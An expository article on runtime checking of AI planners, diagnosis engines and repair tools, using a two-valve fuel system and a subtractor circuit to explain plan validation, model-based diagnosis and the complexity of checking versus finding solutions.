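# Runtime Checking of AI Plans, Diagnoses and Repairs

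## What a runtime checker does with a plan, a diagnosis or a repair

Runtime checking is a method for making an AI system's outputs safer to act on. A separate program, the runtime checker, tests each output before or while the rest of the system acts on it. The generator, which produces the outputs, may be a planner, a diagnosis engine, a repair tool or a language model, and the checker can test its outputs without knowing how it works. If the method succeeds, safety depends on the checker and the model it uses, and a poor generator causes delays and missed goals rather than accidents.

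A planner takes a formal model and a goal and produces a plan of actions (Orlandini, 2014, *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling*). Model-based diagnosis infers which components have failed by comparing observations with a model of how the system should behave. A repair is a change or sequence of actions meant to restore function after a hardware or software fault.

### A tank, an engine and two valves

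A small fuel system illustrates a plan, a diagnosis and a repair. A tank feeds an engine through two parallel valves, A and B. Both start closed, and opening either one lets fuel reach the engine. The goal is to produce thrust, so the planner proposes opening A and then firing the engine. The controller sends both commands, but no thrust follows. The diagnosis tool compares this result with its model and proposes that A is stuck closed. The repair tool then proposes opening B and firing again.

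Spacecraft engineers have worked on larger versions of the same problem. In *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Williams and Nayak (1996) described Livingstone, a program that diagnoses and reconfigures spacecraft hardware. Their example was the main engine system of the Cassini probe, which had two engines and a network of valves that offered several ways to produce thrust. Some were pyro valves, which can change state only once, so a repair that fires the wrong one can't be undone. Livingstone used a single model both to infer what had failed and to choose the new configuration. This saves much work, but one mistake in the model can make both the diagnosis and the repair wrong.

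To check any of this mechanically, someone has to write the system down. A domain model is a formal description of states and actions. In the classical notation, which Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, set out, a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. For the valves:

- Open A: the precondition is that A is closed and the tank holds fuel; the effect is that A is open and fuel is at the engine.
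- Open B: the same, with B in place of A.
- Fire: the precondition is that fuel is at the engine; the effect is thrust.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold at that action's point in the plan and the final state contains the goal. "Open A, fire" and "open B, fire" are both valid, but "fire" alone is not. A program that checks this is called a plan validator.

The test for a diagnosis is different, and *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2014) gives the standard definition. The model consists of logical statements such as "if valve A is healthy, then A is open whenever the controller has commanded it open". A health assignment marks each component as healthy or faulty, and it is a diagnosis if it does not contradict the model and the observations taken together. Marking everything healthy contradicts the missing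 thrust. Marking only A as faulty removes the contradiction, but so does marking only the engine as faulty. A checker that applies this definition will accept either one as a possible diagnosis, even though it may be wrong.

Feldman and colleagues also distinguish models that describe only healthy behaviour from models that describe faults as well, such as a valve stuck closed. The difference matters for repairs because a model without fault descriptions cannot be used to predict what a faulty part will do next. Checking "open B, fire" requires such predictions wherever a faulty part could still affect the result.

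### What acceptance establishes

The specification is the written condition an output must satisfy for the checker to accept it. A sound checker accepts only outputs that satisfy the specification, and a complete checker accepts every output that does. Neither property alone makes a checker useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Practical checkers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. The plan verifier in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) passes a plan only if every precondition is an established fact, or follows from established facts by fixed rules, and if applying the actions in order reaches the goal. The rules never yield a false conclusion but may miss a true one, so the verifier can reject a good plan. Other designs include a separate result for uncertain cases. In *AgentBetta*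 (2026), a system that configures the tools of a small AI agent, the checker returns pass, fail or indeterminate. For safety, an indeterminate result should probably count as a rejection, but it needs a different remedy from a fail because the output may be fine and only the evidence or a tool missing.

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes an output that is wrong. Soundness looks like a guarantee against this, and it is only a partial one. A sound validator would have accepted "open A, fire", and the engine would still have stayed silent. It helps to keep three questions apart:

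1. Does the output satisfy the specification?
2. Does the model match the world?
3. Does the specification capture what people want?

Soundness concerns only whether the output satisfies the specification. In the valve case, the plan satisfied the specification, but the model wrongly represented opening valve A as always letting fuel through.

*RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) describes two ways a model can go wrong. The designer can make a mistake, or the environment can change before or during execution. In the paper's example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material and must avoid contaminated cells on a grid. The planner can account for radiation reported at planning time, but the levels may change while the rover drives. The gap between model and environment is wider when a program learns its own model. *Tycho* (2026) builds models of unfamiliar games from play and then validates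 routes through them. Validation shows that a route is consistent with the learned model, but not that the model is right about game transitions the program has never observed.

A finding that no plan exists also depends on the model being right. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), an exhaustive search that finds no plan proves that no sequence of permitted calls can complete the request, but only for the model the system compiled. If the planner and the checker share a domain model, their agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

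A specification can leave out part of what people want. For example, one that requires only thrust accepts a burn with the spacecraft pointing the wrong way. People who write requirements in ordinary language increasingly have language models translate them into formal ones, and the translation can be wrong without any visible sign. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows that even a flawless checker can enforce the wrong condition.

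### Checking the output or proving the generator correct

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) propose that a program supply a certificate with each answer, extra evidence that a simple checker can use to confirm that particular answer. The checker is usually much simpler than the program, so proving the checker correct may be feasible even when proving the program correct is not. Proving a program correct before anyone uses it is the older goal in software, but it is hard because a correct algorithm can have a faulty implementation, and a full proof strictly requires verifying the compiler, the operating system and the processor too. Testing in advance covers only inputs for which someone already has the right answer.

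Diagnosis engines are hard to test because autonomous systems face an enormous number of possible situations, and traditional tests cover few of them. For this reason Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, built a tool that explores the behaviour of Livingstone applications before use. A runtime monitor checks only the current execution. Ferrando and Cardoso note that it therefore generally needs less computation than methods that analyse every possible execution, and that it needs no access to the system's internals. Runtime checking may be the only practical option when a language model generates the plan, since nobody has proved that such a model plans correctly. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, the guarantees about each executed call come only from the runtime checks, so they hold whatever the language models propose.

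Using a runtime checker instead of proving the planner correct and complete gives up the guarantee of a valid plan whenever one exists. The checker does not produce plans, so it can reject one bad plan after another while the engine stays off. It also does not test the generator on situations that have not come up yet, so the operators learn of a weakness in the generator only when it shows up in operation.

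### When to check

A check can take place before execution, before each action, or after a result comes in. Each moment catches errors that the others miss.

Before execution, the checker has the whole plan, so it can reject the plan because of a later action before the first has changed anything. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, describes this check as a gatekeeper that also returns structured feedback to help the planner refine the plan. At this stage, however, the check relies entirely on the model's predictions.

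A check before each action can use fresh observations. Ferrando and Cardoso's tool generates monitors from the preconditions in a domain model. Before the rover moves right, for instance, the record must contain an observation that the next cell is empty and free of radiation, and no later observation to the contrary. They left effects out of their monitors, partly because the effects of one action are mostly preconditions of the next. With a fuel sensor at the engine, a check before "fire" would reveal that valve A had not opened. Without the sensor, precondition checks would miss the failure, because the first sign of it is the missing thrust, which is an effect of the last action.

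A runtime checker therefore also checks the result after an action. The program in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) predicts the state of a game after each step, compares the prediction with the observed state, and stops at the first mismatch, so every execution also tests the model. This kind of check finds an error only after the action has happened. That is tolerable for a latch valve, which can be switched back, but much less so for a pyro valve, which can fire only once.

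A designer can use all three. *Soteria* (2026), a system for agents that call software tools, first verifies the whole plan. Verification may still be incomplete when the allowed retries run out, and the agent may stray from the plan, so a monitor also checks each proposed call and blocks it if it would break a rule. If a call's result contradicts the tool's description, *Soteria* aborts the run, because the verification relied on that description.

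All of this assumes that actions cannot bypass the checker. In the *Executable World Models* system, the coding agent had direct access to the game and could act without going through the program that made the comparisons.

### What can follow a rejection

Rejecting an output doesn't complete the task, so the designer must also decide what happens next. The main options are to retry, substitute another action, switch to a fallback, stop, or ask a person.

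*VeriPlan* (2025) is a planning tool for everyday users. Its checker lists the rules that a plan breaks and sends the list to both the user and the language model, which then writes a new plan. This kind of retry makes sense when the generator can use the feedback and there is time to wait.

The Remote Agent, software that commanded NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for several days in May 1999, went through most of the options in order. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the sequence for a camera that fails to switch on. The diagnosis module predicts what the sensors should read after the command. If the readings differ, it infers the most likely fault and recommends repeating the command, resetting the device, or reconfiguring the spacecraft to use a redundant system. Opening valve B is a substitution of this last type. If every recovery fails, the executive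 discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby mode and requests a new plan that works without the camera.

Standby is a fallback, meaning a simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over when an output fails its check. Plans in the experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, so the spacecraft had to be able to stay in standby for at least that long. Conventional spacecraft more often enter a safe mode and wait for the ground team. During an orbit insertion there is no time to wait, so stopping is not safe in itself. If the engine shuts down halfway through the burn, the mission may be lost.

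A checker can therefore prevent every violation and still leave all of the users' tasks unfinished. Dantas and colleagues account for both failures with the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks completed correctly and without violating the specification.

### Complexity classes in plain words

How much work a check saves depends on the problem. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The differences are easier to see in a propulsion system with hundreds of valves and pumps than in one with two valves.

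P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Polynomial time is the usual rough standard for a tractable problem.

NP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether there is a diagnosis with at most ten faulty parts. A simple program can confirm a "yes" from a list of the faulty parts and the state of every pipe, although finding that list may take a very long search. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and it includes everything in P.

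For a question in coNP, a "no" answer has short evidence. One example is whether opening valve 212 restores thrust in every state that fits the observations. A single state where thrust is still missing after the valve opens proves that the answer is "no". Evidence for a "yes" has to cover all the states, and nobody knows a form of it that is always short. Claims that something never happens, or that no repair of limited length exists, tend to be of this kind.

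The levels above NP combine the two. An example is the question of whether some repair of at most ten steps restores thrust in every state that fits the observations. The proposed repair is short to write down, but checking it is itself a coNP question. The first of these levels is called Σ₂ᵖ. Feldman and colleagues cite a proof that a close relative of diagnosis, the search for a logical explanation of an observation, is at this level.

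PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the classes above. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan belongs here, partly because *n* facts allow up to 2ⁿ states, so even the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Plan existence, for example, is PSPACE-complete. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though nearly all researchers expect that it does. Hardness results also describe worst cases, and Aiello and Georgievski caution that they may be a very poor guide to the problems that arise in a given domain, which is why planning researchers also measure their programs on benchmarks.

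## Proofs about plans: checking one against finding one

A plan validator does not need to search. It reads a classical plan from start to finish and keeps a record of the facts that hold:

1. Start with the facts of the initial state.
2. Take the next action and look up its preconditions. If any of them is missing from the record, reject the plan.
3. Delete the facts that the action makes false and add the facts that it makes true. If actions remain, go back to step 2.
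4. Accept the plan if the record now contains every goal fact. Otherwise reject it.

An action *a* with a set of preconditions pre(*a*) can run in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. It deletes the facts in del(*a*) and adds those in add(*a*), so the next state is *s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

For the valve plan "open A, fire", the record starts with three facts: A is closed, B is closed, and the tank holds fuel. Opening A requires that A is closed and that the tank holds fuel. Both facts are in the record, so the validator deletes "A is closed" and adds "A is open" and "fuel is at the engine". Firing requires fuel at the engine, which is now in the record, so the validator adds thrust. Thrust is the goal, so the validator accepts the plan.

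The run takes eight small operations: five for opening A (two lookups, one deletion and two additions), two for firing and one for the goal. For a plan of *n* actions that each involve at most *m* operations, and a goal of *g* facts, the validator needs at most *n* × *m* + *g* operations. Doubling the length of the plan roughly doubles the work.

Domain models often contain templates such as "open valve *x*" instead of a separate entry for each valve. The validator must then also confirm that each action in the plan fits a template. This only requires matching names, so the check still takes polynomial time, as Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*.

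### Why finding a plan is harder

Suppose a planner has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a program that tested a billion every second would need about 3,200 years to test them all. Validating one sequence takes 20 rounds of the procedure above.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because real planners don't try sequences one by one. Many sequences lead to the same state, and good planners skip most of the rest by estimating the distance to the goal. So the large number of sequences alone doesn't show that finding a plan is hard. Showing that requires a result about every possible method, and complexity theory provides something close to one.

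Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. His hardness proof turns an arbitrary program with limited memory into a planning problem. Facts represent the contents of the memory and actions represent the program's steps, so a plan exists exactly when the program reaches its accepting state. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

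The other part of the result is that a polynomial amount of memory is enough. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure that shows this. To find out whether one state can lead to another within 1,024 steps, the program tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks whether each half can be done within 512 steps, splitting those halves again in the same way. With 20 facts there may be over a million states, but the program never has more than about 20 of these nested checks open at once, so it uses little memory, though it takes an enormous amount of time.

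The problem becomes easier if the plan has to be short. Lin and colleagues list the question "is there a plan of at most *k* steps?" twice, because the answer depends on how *k* is written. In binary, a limit of one million takes only 20 digits, so the plan may be far longer than the description of the problem, and the question remains PSPACE-complete. If *k* is written as a row of tally marks, the plan can't be much longer than the input. The plan is then short evidence for a "yes" that the validator can check in polynomial time, so the question is in NP.

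The problem is still NP-complete, because planning can encode the problem of satisfying a logical formula. For each variable in the formula, one action sets it to true and another sets it to false. Further actions mark the parts of the formula that these choices satisfy. A plan that marks every part exists only if some set of choices satisfies the whole formula, and nobody knows a method that always finds such choices quickly.

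The bounded case is probably more relevant in practice. Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues (2014) observe in *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* that plans have polynomial length in most commonly used planning benchmark domains.

These results don't prove that finding a plan of bounded length takes more work than checking one. Such a proof would also settle whether P differs from NP. Stronger results exist for some richer problems. When the model includes templates and the length limit is written in binary, deciding whether a plan exists is complete for NEXPTIME, a class above PSPACE. Eiter and colleagues point out that problems complete for this class provably need exponential time. However, the plans may themselves be exponentially long, so this doesn't establish a gap between finding and checking plans of moderate length.

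### Plans that are too long to check cheaply

The validator runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, which includes the plan. Some small problems have only very long plans. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never places a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 30 discs, that is over a billion.

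Eiter and colleagues give an even simpler case, an *n*-bit counter with an action that adds one to it. Getting from all zeros to all ones also takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

A validator has to check every one of these moves, so its work grows exponentially with the number of discs. I don't think this matters much for runtime checking, because whoever executes the plan has to make the same moves. At one move a second, the 20-disc plan takes twelve days to carry out, while a computer can validate it in a second or so. The validator also doesn't need to store the plan, because it can read the moves one at a time and keep only the current state.

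The plan's length matters more when a planner outputs a short procedure that generates the moves. The checker must then either run the procedure to the end or prove something about it, which is a different and harder task.

### Where checking itself becomes hard

The validator is fast because the starting state of a classical plan is known, each action has one outcome, and the specification contains only preconditions and a goal. Checking becomes hard once any of these assumptions fails.

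In hierarchical planning, the user starts with broad tasks, and the model contains methods for breaking each task into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which breaks down into leaving the house, travelling, and getting set up at the office. A person can leave the house by the stairs or the elevator. A valid plan must be executable, and it must be obtainable by applying the methods to the original tasks.

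A bare list of actions doesn't show which task each action belongs to or which methods the planner used, so the checker has to reconstruct both. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this check is NP-complete, even when the actions are already known to be executable in the given order.

Brand and colleagues show that checking a plan can be hard even when the tasks need no breaking down, there are only two kinds of action, and the actions have no preconditions or effects. In their proof, the tasks form separate chains, each with a fixed internal order, and the checker must decide whether the plan is an interleaving of the chains. Suppose one crew has the list "open, close", another has "open, open", and the plan reads "open, close, open, open". If the checker assigns the first "open" to the second crew, neither crew's next step is "close"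 and it has to backtrack. Checking is easy with two crews, but the number of possible assignments can grow exponentially with the number of crews.

Several restrictions make the check easy again. Brand and colleagues prove that checking takes polynomial time for such ready-to-execute tasks if the number of parallel chains stays below a fixed limit. If the tasks and all the methods are completely ordered, checking a plan is like parsing a sentence with a grammar, which computers do quickly. The most direct remedy is to have the planner output its breakdown along with the plan, so the checker can confirm each step instead of searching for the breakdown. A designer can also drop the hierarchy from the specification if it served only to guide the search, but this would be a mistake if the methods record approved procedures that operators have to follow.

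Templates make the hierarchical check harder still, although they made little difference to the classical one. Lin and colleagues prove that it becomes PSPACE-hard. They represent each state of a classical planning problem as a task and each action as a method that replaces one state with the next. Checking a single plan then requires solving the whole classical problem. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) identifies easier subclasses by restricting the order of tasks within methods and the number of tasks a method can introduce.

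**Unknown starting states.** After the failed burn, the controller may know that at most one valve is stuck, but not which one. It could use the plan "open A, open B, fire", which works whether A is stuck, B is stuck or neither is. A checker can confirm this by running the ordinary validation three times, once for each starting state. If each of 20 valves could be stuck or healthy, there would be 1,048,576 starting states to check.

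Eiter and colleagues prove that checking such a plan is coNP-complete if a program can quickly tell whether an action has a legal outcome. The problem is just as hard for plans of a fixed, short length, so the difficulty comes from the number of starting states rather than the number of steps.

A check needs less computation if it tracks only the facts that are certain. Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, defines a rule of this kind for actions whose effects depend on conditions. An action is illegal if any of its effects depends on something unknown. His example is the typesetting program LaTeX, which produces correct citations only if a bibliography file is present. Under this rule, a plan can't run LaTeX when it is unknown whether the file is there.

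Nebel proves that whenever the rule gives a result, that result describes exactly the states that can follow. The check is therefore sound, and it is fast if the conditions are plain lists of facts. But it would reject "open A, open B, fire" at the first action, because whether opening A brings fuel to the engine depends on whether A is stuck. Nebel calls his rule one arbitrary choice among several. A checker could instead mark the fuel as uncertain and continue, but it would still reject the plan, because neither valve alone guarantees fuel.

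**Actions with indirect effects.** Hoffmann and colleagues studied planning that combines several web services to meet a request. A web service is a program that other programs call over a network, for instance to book a train ticket. The domain model contains integrity constraints, which are rules that must hold in every state, such as "every train ticket is a ticket". When an action changes one fact, these rules may force other facts to change too, and the action's description doesn't list those further changes.

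The valves show why this is difficult. Suppose that, under one rule, A and B can never both be open unless a relief line is open. A is open, B and the relief line are closed, and the plan opens B. To satisfy the rule, either A must close or the relief line must open. Hoffmann and colleagues use a standard definition in which an outcome is possible if it satisfies the rules and no other permitted outcome changes strictly less. Both outcomes meet this definition, and a plan has to succeed in each.

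To reject a plan, one must therefore name an outcome in which it fails and show that this outcome is possible, which means ruling out every permitted outcome that changes less. This second search, inside the first, makes the check Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ relates to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP does to NP. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the check is this hard even for a plan with one action and one direct effect, starting from a fully known state. Deciding whether a plan of bounded length exists is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level higher. Because services can keep creating new objects, the question is undecidable without a bound on length, meaning that no program can always answer it.

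Hoffmann and colleagues also found a restriction that brings checking back to coNP. It requires every effect to involve an object that the action has just created, such as a new ticket, so that no older fact has to change. This suits many booking services but not hardware, where opening a valve changes an object that already exists.

The table compares the work of checking with the work of deciding whether a plan of polynomially bounded length exists.

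| Kind of planning | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | in P | NP-complete |
| Hierarchical, no templates, breakdown not supplied | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Unknown starting state | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Web services with integrity constraints | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

In three of the four rows, checking a plan is one level easier than finding one. For hierarchical plans, the two are in the same complexity class, so a checker that receives only the actions may have to solve a problem as hard as the planner's. Only classical plans can be checked quickly in the worst case. For the others, a designer has to ask for more evidence, restrict the model, or accept a checker that rejects some good plans.

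### Claims that a plan is shortest, or that none exists

Confirming that a plan is the shortest possible is much harder than confirming that it works. For a 20-step plan with ten choices at each step, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ shorter sequences, and the plan is the shortest only if all of them fail. Lin and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan is the shortest possible is coNP-complete for classical planning.

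Checking is still coNP-complete if the claim is weakened to say that the plan is within a given number of steps of the shortest. If the specification needs to limit a plan's length or resource use, it is better to state a fixed limit, such as "at most 20 steps" or "at most three kilograms of fuel", which can be checked by counting the steps or adding up the fuel used.

A claim that no plan exists is even harder to check. Even a plan that would refute the claim may be exponentially long. If a planner wrongly reports that no repair exists, the controller may abandon a device it could have recovered. A simple checker can confirm the plans a planner finds, but it can confirm a report that no plan exists only if the planner also supplies a certificate of unsolvability.

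### Rechecking a plan while it runs

A plan that was valid at the start may become invalid when something unexpected happens. The controller could revalidate the remaining actions after every step, starting from the latest observations. For a plan of 20 actions, this takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 action checks. A single backward pass through the plan achieves the same result with less computation.

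The pass starts from the goal and asks what must be true before the last action for the goal to hold after it. Two kinds of fact are necessary: the action's own preconditions, and whatever the goal requires that the action doesn't supply. The same question about the second-to-last action then gives the condition before that one, and so on to the start. In symbols, if *C* is the condition after action *a*, the condition before it is

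pre(*a*) ∪ (*C* \ add(*a*)),

as long as *a* doesn't destroy anything in *C*. If it does, no starting state can make the rest of the plan work.

The goal of the repair "open B, fire" is thrust. Firing produces thrust only if there is fuel at the engine, so that is the condition before "fire". Opening B supplies that fuel if B is closed and the tank holds fuel, so that is the condition before "open B". The controller stores both conditions and, before each step, compares the relevant one with the current state. For classical actions, the remaining plan reaches the goal if and only if its condition holds, assuming that the model is right and nothing else changes.

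This check can warn earlier than a check of the next action's preconditions. In the example from Ferrando and Cardoso, the rover moves right, inspects the first tank, moves down twice and inspects the second tank. Suppose a sensor detects radiation in the rover's final cell just after the first move. A monitor that tests only the next action would not raise an alarm until the rover was about to enter that cell, three actions later. The backward condition requires the cell to be free of radiation from the start, so the controller can stop the rover before it drives there.

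Checking the condition also avoids false alarms. If radiation appears in a cell that the remaining actions never enter, the plan can continue because the condition doesn't involve that cell. If fuel is already at the engine before the controller opens B, the state satisfies the condition for "fire", and the controller can skip opening B.

All of this requires the controller to observe the facts in the condition. If it has no fuel sensor, it can only assume that the fuel arrived. The conditions also become more complicated when an action's effects depend on circumstances, because "B is closed" may turn into a long formula with many alternatives.

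Ferrando and Cardoso describe an earlier system for spacecraft autonomy, by Bozzano and colleagues, that rechecks the rest of a plan in a related way. When the environment or the use of resources departs from what the planner assumed, the system works out new assumptions and checks the remaining plan against them. If the plan passes, the system continues with it. Otherwise, it makes a new plan.

### Checking a plan again after a change

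The stored conditions also help when a planner changes part of a plan. Suppose it replaces three actions in the middle of a 1,000-action plan. The validator already has the state before the first replacement, so it can run the three new actions from there and check whether the resulting state meets the stored condition for the next old action. If it does, the whole new plan is valid. This takes three rounds and one comparison instead of 1,000 rounds.

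Larger savings are possible for plans that branch and never end. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) studies plans for groups of robots, such as two planetary rovers and a lander, that change their own behaviour during a mission. Each plan is a network of states, with rules for moving between them. One requirement might be that a rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting. Another might be that the lander eventually receives whatever a rover delivers.

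Verifying such a plan means searching every combination of states the robots can reach, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. In Gordon's larger tests, three robots with 45 states each gave 91,125 combinations. But much of that search is unnecessary if the old plan met the requirement and a robot has changed only one transition.

Gordon proved that some kinds of change can never break certain requirements, so those requirements don't need to be checked again after such changes. For other changes, she wrote incremental checks that cover only what the change could affect. The simplest applies when a change allows one extra action in some state and the requirement has the form "never do X". The old plan never did X, so the program only has to test whether the new action is X.

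Gordon compared these specialised checks with a full search in 30 runs on randomly generated plans. For "never" requirements, the full search took 0.205 seconds on average and the specialised check took 0.000002 seconds, making it about 100,000 times faster. For requirements that one action must eventually follow another, the full search took about 2,871 seconds and the specialised check took 0.000006 seconds, which gives the speed-up of nearly half a billion times that she reports.

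Much of the half-billion figure probably comes from listing every violation, which a runtime checker doesn't need to do before it rejects a change. In those runs, the full search recorded about 12,550 violations on average, and each one can trigger another long search, whereas the specialised test stops at the first sign of a violation. In a separate experiment with a different kind of change and no violations, a full check of the same type of requirement took only 0.77 seconds. The figure of 100,000 is a better guide to what the specialised tests save.

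More general incremental checks were less consistently fast. One that handles many kinds of change was almost as fast as the specialised test for "never" requirements. For the "must eventually follow" requirements, it took about 2,424 seconds and was only 1.2 times faster than the full search. In the experiment without violations, it was about eight times faster. In the worst case it saves nothing, because a single change can affect every combination of states that the robots can reach.

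The fastest test for "must eventually follow" requirements is sound but not complete. It may reject a safe change, for instance because the required response comes later in the plan than the test checks. Both specialised tests also require that the old plan passed its check, that the exact changes are known, and that there is a single plan, either for one robot or shared by the whole group. If each robot has its own plan, one small change can create new combinations elsewhere.

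In a later interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Gordon, by then Diana Spears, said that her test plans were tiny compared with those that real agents would use. Incremental checks could be more valuable on larger plans, where a full search takes longer. But she said that she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems, and that over her career she had come to favour checking systems while they run.

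## Proofs about diagnoses and repairs: what a consistency check can establish

A plan validator confirms that a plan works in the model. The standard check on a diagnosis confirms only that the diagnosis is consistent with the model and the observations, so it could be true. Raymond Reiter published this approach in 1987, and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published it separately that year.

Write SD for the system description, α for the observation and *h*ᵢ for the statement that component *i* is healthy. A health assignment ω, which makes each *h*ᵢ true or false, is a diagnosis if and only if

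SD ∧ α ∧ ω

is satisfiable, which means that some choice of values for everything unobserved makes the whole formula true.

In a weak-fault model, SD contains only statements of the form *h*ᵢ ⇒ *F*ᵢ, where *F*ᵢ describes how component *i* behaves when healthy. If the component is faulty, the statement holds whatever the component does. A strong-fault model adds statements of the form ¬*h*ᵢ ⇒ *G*ᵢ, which describe how the component behaves when faulty.

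### A circuit with seven gates

Feldman and colleagues use a small circuit that subtracts binary digits. It takes a digit *x*, subtracts a digit *y* and the previous column's borrow *p*, and outputs a difference *d* and a new borrow *b*. Nobody can observe the internal wires *i*, *j*, *k*, *l* and *m*.

| Gate | Output when healthy | Output when faulty (strong-fault model only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *i* is 1 if exactly one of *y* and *p* is 1 | *i* equals *y* |
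| 2 | *d* is 1 if exactly one of *x* and *i* is 1 | *d* equals *x* |
| 3 | *j* is 1 if *y* or *p* is 1 | *j* is always 1 |
| 4 | *m* is 1 if *l* and *j* are both 1 | *m* is always 0 |
| 5 | *b* is 1 if *m* or *k* is 1 | *b* is always 1 |
| 6 | *l* is the opposite of *x* | *l* equals *x* |
| 7 | *k* is 1 if *y* and *p* are both 1 | *k* is always 0 |

Suppose all three inputs are 1, and the circuit outputs *d* = 0 and *b* = 1. The correct difference is 1, so *d* is wrong and *b* is right. If gate 1 is healthy, *i* is 0, and if gate 2 is healthy as well, *d* must be 1. So gates 1 and 2 can't both be healthy. In the weak-fault model this is the only contradiction. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label the seven gates healthy or faulty. The check rejects the 32 that label gates 1 and 2 both healthy and passes the other 96.

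One of the 96 assignments marks all seven gates as faulty. A weak-fault model describes only how working gates behave, so this assignment is consistent with every possible observation. A diagnosis tool that always returned it would therefore pass every consistency check.

Passing the check therefore doesn't identify the fault. Gate 1 is faulty in 64 of the 96 diagnoses. Gate 5 is faulty in exactly half of them, so the check gives no information about whether that gate is faulty.

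A set of components that can't all be healthy is called a conflict. Here the only minimal conflict is gates 1 and 2. In a weak-fault model, an assignment is a diagnosis exactly when it marks at least one component in every conflict as faulty. A checker with a complete list of minimal conflicts could test a diagnosis against each one. But the list is often too long to write down, because the number of minimal conflicts tends to grow exponentially even for simple problems (Darwiche, *Model-Based Diagnosis using Structured System Descriptions*).

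### Adding descriptions of faults

The strong-fault model rules out most of the diagnoses for the same observation. A faulty gate 2 would copy *x* and output 1, but *d* is 0, so gate 2 must be healthy. Then *i* must be 1, which happens only if gate 1 is faulty. Checking the other gates leaves 26 of the 96 diagnoses, and gate 1 is faulty in all of them. When *x* is 0, *y* and *p* are 1, and both outputs are wrong, the strong-fault model reduces the number of diagnoses from 69 to 6.

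The sharper answer depends on the fault descriptions. If gate 2 has failed in a way they omit, with its output stuck at 0, the strong-fault model rules out a fault in gate 2 and diagnoses one in a healthy gate. The weak-fault model's 96 diagnoses would still have included the true one. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) makes explicit the assumption that the model must allow every behaviour the system can show. A strong-fault model meets this condition only if its designer has thought of every way each part can fail.

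Operators usually want a definite statement, such as "gate 1 is faulty". A checker can test this with a different query. It adds "gate 1 is healthy" to the model and the observation, and confirms the claim if the result is a contradiction. Deciding whether the claim holds in this sense is a coNP problem.

Diagnoses of systems that change over time can involve the same fault more than once, or faults in a particular order. Grastien and colleagues give an example from a database of employment records. One worker starts a job, leaves it, has the contract for that job converted, leaves it again, and then starts work elsewhere. Nobody can convert or leave a job that has already ended, so the record contains an error. The conversion may have been a new start with the same employer, or the first departure may never have happened and some details of the later entries may be wrong. Either correction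 makes the record consistent, so a tool has to return all the minimal corrections and let a person choose.

A checker can test each entry on a list of minimal corrections. Confirming that the list is complete is much harder, because the checker has to show that no other minimal correction exists. If faults can repeat, it has to rule out infinitely many possibilities.

### What each requirement costs to check

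Deciding whether a health assignment is consistent is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete in general. The check becomes easy if the generator also supplies the internal values. For the subtractor, these are the values of *i*, *j*, *k*, *l* and *m*, and the checker only has to evaluate seven short formulas. SAT solvers, the programs that solve satisfiability problems, produce such values anyway.

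If a diagnosis only has to be consistent, checking one is not generally easier than finding one. In a weak-fault model, a generator can output "everything is broken" without any computation, while a checker that receives a more specific diagnosis without internal values may have to solve an NP-complete problem. Consistency alone is too weak a requirement, so designers usually add another.

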